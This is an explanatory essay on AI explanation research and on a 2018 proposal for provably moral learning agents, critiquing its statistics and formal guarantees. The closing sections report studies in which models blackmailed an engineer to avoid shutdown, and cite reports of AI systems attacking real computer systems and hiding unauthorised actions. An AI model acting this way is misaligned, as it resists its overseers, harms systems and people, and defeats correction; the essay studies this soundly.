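Explaining decisions is one way to make a system more transparent. Cohen's group has long worked on fitting explanations to the user. In 1986 her student Peter van Beek wrote a master's thesis on user-specific explanations from expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a problem. Chambers, Cohen and colleagues returned to the subject in *Creating a User Model to Support User-Specific Explanations of AI Systems* (2022). Chambers then tested a revised model on 42 students at Waterloo in *User-specific explanations of AI systems attuned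 to psychological profiles* (2023).

The model chooses between no explanation, a picture, a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the decision, and a short text. It does this by adding up points for the person and the situation:

| Factor | Adds points | Subtracts points |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Bad: 3 | Good: 3 |
| Neuroticism | High: 2 | Low: 2 |
| Extroversion | Low: 2 | High: 2 |
| Anxiety about AI | High: 1 | Low: 1 |
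| Importance | Important: 1 | Unimportant: 1 |

People close to the average on a trait get no points for it. Those who total −4 or less get no explanation, those between −3 and −1 get a picture, those between 0 and 3 get the chart, and those above 3 get the text. Chambers based the points on earlier research, which linked neuroticism to lower trust in AI and extroversion to higher trust. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses two people a loan that matters to them. If one is neurotic, introverted and anxious about AI, that person scores 9 and gets the text, while the other, who has the opposite traits, scores −1 and gets a picture.

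The students filled in questionnaires about the three traits and then read eight scenarios, such as an airport baggage check and a business loan. They saw the four explanations for each scenario, marked every one that would make them confident enough to trust the AI's decision, and ranked all four.

To evaluate the model, Chambers paired students with similar personalities. The model chose an explanation for one student in each pair and a random number generator chose one for the other. The students then swapped. In 102 comparisons only the model's choice was acceptable, and in 71 only the random choice was. Chambers concludes that the model did significantly better than chance, with a probability of 0.004. But this is the probability of getting exactly 102 wins by chance. The probability of a gap at least this large in either direction is about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold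 of 0.05.

But other figures in the thesis suggest that the model had almost no advantage over random choice. The 42 students gave 336 answers and accepted about two of the four explanations each time, so a random choice should be acceptable in about 172 cases, compared with 176 for the model's choice. The random choices must have succeeded only 145 times, which is unusually few, to produce the result of 102 to 71. Averaging over many rounds of random choices would have removed most of the difference.

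Giving everyone the text explanation would have worked much better than fitting the explanation to the person. The students accepted the text in 285 cases, or 85%, and 39 of the 42 ranked it first. Chambers calls random choice a weak baseline and suggests comparing the model with one that favours text. The students accepted having no explanation only nine times. Chambers notes that this may be because they saw that option next to three fuller ones, and because, as university students, they may have wanted more detail than other people.

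The study also measured whether students found an explanation acceptable, which is different from whether it helped them judge the AI. Chambers cites a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that transparency can make a model's mistakes harder to detect and correct. In one scenario, an AI system advises a pesticide maker to spend a quarter more on chemicals, and a student could find the explanation convincing without being able to tell whether the advice was right.

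## The 2018 proposal for provably moral learning agents

An AI system can give a convincing explanation for a bad decision, so some researchers have looked for proof that a system will decide well. In *Moral Preferences*, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked how anyone could prove that a system that learns from data will never do anything wrong. For example, a butler robot should not cook the cat when the fridge is empty, and a self-driving car should not run over pedestrians to get its owner home on time. A programmer could write a rule against each of these acts, but Rossi notes that writing rules for every situation works only in very narrow domains. A system that learns by observing people could miss basic ethical principles, and machine learning does not ensure that what it learns is correct.

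Shaw and colleagues argued that, in general, nobody can prove an agent moral. A proof would need a way to classify every action as moral or immoral, and ethical theories classify actions differently. Immanuel Kant held that lying is wrong even to save a life, whereas John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, judged a lie by its consequences. One can therefore prove an agent moral only according to a stated theory, and only in a limited range of situations.

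The team published this argument twice in 2018, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and at the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018) lists the AIES version among the posters. The two abstracts differ only in wording.

### Human standards and four qualities

Shaw and colleagues ask that machines behave at least as well as people, rather than perfectly. People take years to learn their morals and sometimes act wrongly even then. The team would therefore tolerate misbehaviour from a machine that is still learning, and even the occasional machine that never learns, as long as the population of machines largely follows its society's moral laws.

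This standard is more lenient than it sounds. Children learn morals under supervision and with little power to do harm, while a company could put a half-trained agent in charge of loans or medicines. Copies of a program also share the same faults, so a mistaken view about consent that would affect only one doctor's patients would, in a widely used program, affect patients in many places at once.

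The team also asks for four qualities that do not depend on which morals a society holds. Robustness means an untrained agent can learn the morals of any society, and a trained one can adapt if it moves to another. Consistency means its principles do not contradict one another. Universality, an idea the team takes from Kant, means its principles apply to every member of the society. Simplicity means having as few firm principles as possible, since a long list of arbitrary restrictions could be consistent and universal.

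An agent could have all four qualities and still behave terribly. In a society with slavery, a robust agent would learn that nobody may help a slave escape. That principle is simple, applies to everyone, and is consistent with the society's other beliefs. Kant also required that one could will everybody to follow the principle. Shaw and colleagues think morality has no objective detailed rules, but they do not think it is wholly subjective. Their four qualities leave out whatever objective part remains.

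### How many examples are enough

To get a proof, the team treats moral behaviour as a rule that assigns an action to every situation. In their example of an epidemic, the situation is how deadly and contagious the disease is, and the actions include isolating patients and giving them an unsafe vaccine. The agent learns from examples of situations paired with the best action for each. It learns to score every action in a given situation and takes the one with the highest score. The key measure is the generalization error, or how often the learned rule is wrong on cases it was not trained on.

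Examples alone cannot keep this error low. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible true rule. A method does better only if its assumptions suit the problem. Shaw and colleagues illustrate this with a standard neural network and a method that gives each new case the action of the nearest stored prototype. Both fit the training examples perfectly, but the prototype method makes fewer mistakes on new cases because the team generated the true rule in much the same way.

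Suppose, then, that the true rule belongs to a known family, H, which contains |H| possible rules. Shaw and colleagues take a formula from the theory of probably approximately correct learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned rule's error is no more than ε, it is enough to have m examples, where

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| − ln δ)

If a rule is wrong in more than a share ε of cases, the probability that it still matches m random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such rule in the family matches all m examples is therefore less than |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

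Take a family of rules with 10 adjustable parameters, each with 100 possible values, so that |H| is 100^10. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the agent needs 5,066 examples. Other choices give these figures:

| Parameters | Values for each | Error allowed (ε) | Chance of failure (δ) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5,066 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5,296 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 50,657 |
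| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 46,513 |
| 1 billion | 65,536 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1.1 trillion |

Greater confidence requires few additional examples, but a lower error rate or a more flexible family of rules requires many more. The last row corresponds to a neural network that is small by current standards, and nobody has a trillion moral decisions with reliable labels. Shaw and colleagues point out that far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but this is not guaranteed without more information about H.

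The guarantee also requires every training example to be labelled correctly, which brings back the question of whose ethics to use. The agent must find a rule that fits all the examples, and it must later meet the same mix of situations as in training. Shaw and colleagues assume that the training examples are drawn evenly from all possible situations, but real situations are not evenly spread. Mild, common diseases, for example, would turn up far more often than in the training set.

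Even if all of this holds, the formula limits only the average error. If one patient in 200 has a rare immune disorder, a rule could be wrong about all of them and still meet the 1% limit. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could get 100 of them wrong, and a fatal mistake has the same weight as a trivial one in the formula. The formula therefore cannot guarantee that nothing wrong will ever happen, which is the assurance Rossi asked about.

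Shaw and colleagues concede that finding a suitable family of rules and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. This is serious because the difficulty of writing rules is a main reason for learning them. In response, they propose other ways to evaluate what an agent has learned.

### Agreement between agents

One of Shaw and colleagues' proposals is to have many agents explore different parts of society at once, learn from one another, and settle on shared principles. A single agent that moves between groups with different morals might keep adapting to whichever group it met last. Its designers could make it learn more slowly over time, but then it would no longer adapt to a new society.

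They borrow a result about networks that reach consensus by averaging. If xᵢ is agent i's position and αᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j, its position changes at the rate

−Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

so each agent keeps moving towards the agents it listens to. If the agents are in contact often enough, they all end up at the same point.

Suppose three agents each decide what share of a scarce vaccine to reserve for the elderly. Two start at 0 and one at 0.9. If they weight one another equally, they settle at 0.3. If the third agent gives the others no weight, all three end up at 0.9. The theorem guarantees agreement in both cases, but nobody can tell from the agreement what share would be right.

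Averaging can also turn two good policies into a bad one. If one car would avoid a pedestrian by steering left and another by steering right, the average is to drive straight ahead.

Many moral principles are not numbers that agents can average. For these, Shaw and colleagues suggest that each agent broadcast what it did and in what situation, as a training example for the others. They write that any agent able to learn from others will then reach consensus with them, but the theorem does not prove this. Suppose two agents disagree about whether to tell a patient bad news, and each copies the other's last action. Both learn from each other, but if they act at the same moment, they will swap positions forever.

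The network may include people, and the team expects them to converge with the machines, so the machines can change the people. For example, one person at 0 and nine agents at 0.9, all with equal weights, would settle at 0.81. Shaw and colleagues hope that artificial agents will take an active part in developing society's ethics, but under this scheme the agents' influence would grow with their number, whether or not their views were good.

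### Trusting agents with similar morals

Complete agreement can be undesirable, because two groups with incompatible principles might end up with a compromise that suits neither. Shaw and colleagues therefore have each agent decide whom to learn from. When it sees another agent take an action, a, it estimates the probability that the other agent is acting morally, M, with Bayes' rule:

P(M | a) = P(a | M)P(M) / [P(a | M)P(M) + P(a | not M)P(not M)]

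The weight αᵢⱼ in the averaging formula rises and falls with this probability. If the observer concludes that the other agent is fully immoral, it can set the weight to zero and ignore that agent from then on.

The observer judges other agents by its own current principles. In Cohen's marketplaces, a buyer could compare an advisor's rating with its own experience of the same seller, but no later outcome shows that a moral judgement was correct. An observer with bad principles would therefore trust better agents less and listen more to those that share its faults.

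This method also works against robustness. An agent might move from a society in which families make medical decisions to one in which patients make their own, and see a doctor follow a patient's wishes against the family's. Suppose that, by the agent's principles, a moral doctor would do this 10% of the time and an immoral one 50%. If the agent's trust in the doctor starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.17 after one such case and to 0.04 after two, so the agent nearly stops learning from the people whose morals it was supposed to adopt.

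Shaw and colleagues cite simulations by Erik Olsson in which agents with Bayesian trust sometimes formed clusters that agreed and sometimes polarized. They see separate clusters as an advantage, since each could specialize in the morals of one group. They also argue that agents will end up with human morals because their initial training uses human data. This is plausible for an agent whose morals start out close to those of the people around it, but if they start out far away, the same mechanism could keep them there.

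### Checking for contradictions

The team's other method is to look for contradictions inside a single agent. In a neural network, the inputs would stand for simple statements, such as "the patient is in danger". The checker would then assign each later unit the logical sentence that fits it best, and test whether the sentences in each layer can all be true together. If they cannot, it would flag this, and the agent would have to change or drop one of the conflicting principles.

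In the team's illustration, a set of sentences passes if at least one combination of true and false values makes them all true. Such a test would miss many moral conflicts. For example, the rules "if a patient is in danger, treat them" and "if a patient refuses treatment, do not treat them" pass because both hold for a patient who is in danger and accepts treatment. They conflict only when a patient in danger refuses. A useful checker would have to test the rules in each situation that might arise, which is a much larger task.

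Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that checking a large network after every update would take too much computation, and they do not aim to catch every inconsistency. The sentences are also approximations, so they could be consistent when the network's behaviour is not. Even perfect consistency would not guarantee moral behaviour, because an agent could consistently cheat every customer.

In the complete design, an agent first learns from prepared examples, and people can check the result before it goes into use. One version of the model then makes decisions while the agent updates a copy from the behaviour it observes. The copy goes through the consistency check and a simulation of many agents, which tests whether its rules lead to a stable outcome. If the copy passes, it replaces the working version; otherwise, the agent restores the earlier model. The design has no step for an agent in use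 to ask a person about a case it is unsure of, although Cohen had spent years on that problem.

Shaw and colleagues did not build or test this system. Their proposed next steps are to find ways to measure moral factors for a training set, build a working prototype of the consistency checker, and then build a multiagent system to test whether moral behaviour converges. Their proofs are therefore about idealized learners, and it is unknown whether a real learner would meet the conditions.

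### The case against fixed rules

Shaw and colleagues argue that hard-coded values make an agent less adaptable and risk building in the developer's biases. They also reject Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson's proposal that a consensus of ethicists should determine how agents may behave. They argue that agents with trust models should come to share society's values without such rules.

The developer still influences a learning agent by choosing the examples, the family of rules and the agents that it trusts at first. The agent also picks up the biases of the people it observes. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its launch, after Twitter users got it to post racist messages. The trust model might have helped Tay ignore those users, but only if earlier training had given Tay principles that their messages violated.

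The proposal seems to have drawn little direct response. Cohen did not work only on learned morals. Her listed publications include *An Architecture for a Military AI System with Ethical Rules*, from the same 2018 symposium series. Explicit rules make more sense in a military setting, because armed forces already have written laws of war and rules of engagement, and the domain is narrower than everyday life. Shaw and colleagues' tolerance of agents that are still learning would also be hard to defend where a mistake can kill someone.

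Rossi had asked how to combine rules with learning, and some current systems do this by training a model on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. The document plays a large part in training, so the values Anthropic tries to give Claude are openly written down. But Claude still has to learn them, and its behaviour may differ from the text.

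### Whether moral training carries over

The sample-size formula assumes that an agent will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in training. Anthropic's experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) address this assumption. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where the AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. After the team trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, the rate fell only to 15%.

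The reasons given in the examples mattered more. When the AI in the training examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Shaw and colleagues' agents learn from pairs of situations and actions, which contain no reasons. Their formula counts the number of examples an agent has, but Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the examples can matter at least as much.

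Training also worked on a quite different task, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

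The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly on familiar cases without having learned much that applies elsewhere.

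These results are encouraging for learned morals, but they come from particular tests. Kutasov and colleagues write that a score of zero on their dilemmas does not guarantee safety in every situation, and they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team argues that researchers increasingly need to look inside models to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will affect alignment. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

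Lindsey's team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, which is close to what the 2018 consistency checker would need. The team now focuses more on finding the causes of particular failures and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Such detection has become more urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on explanations written for users, but a model that learns to write good explanations may still act for other reasons.
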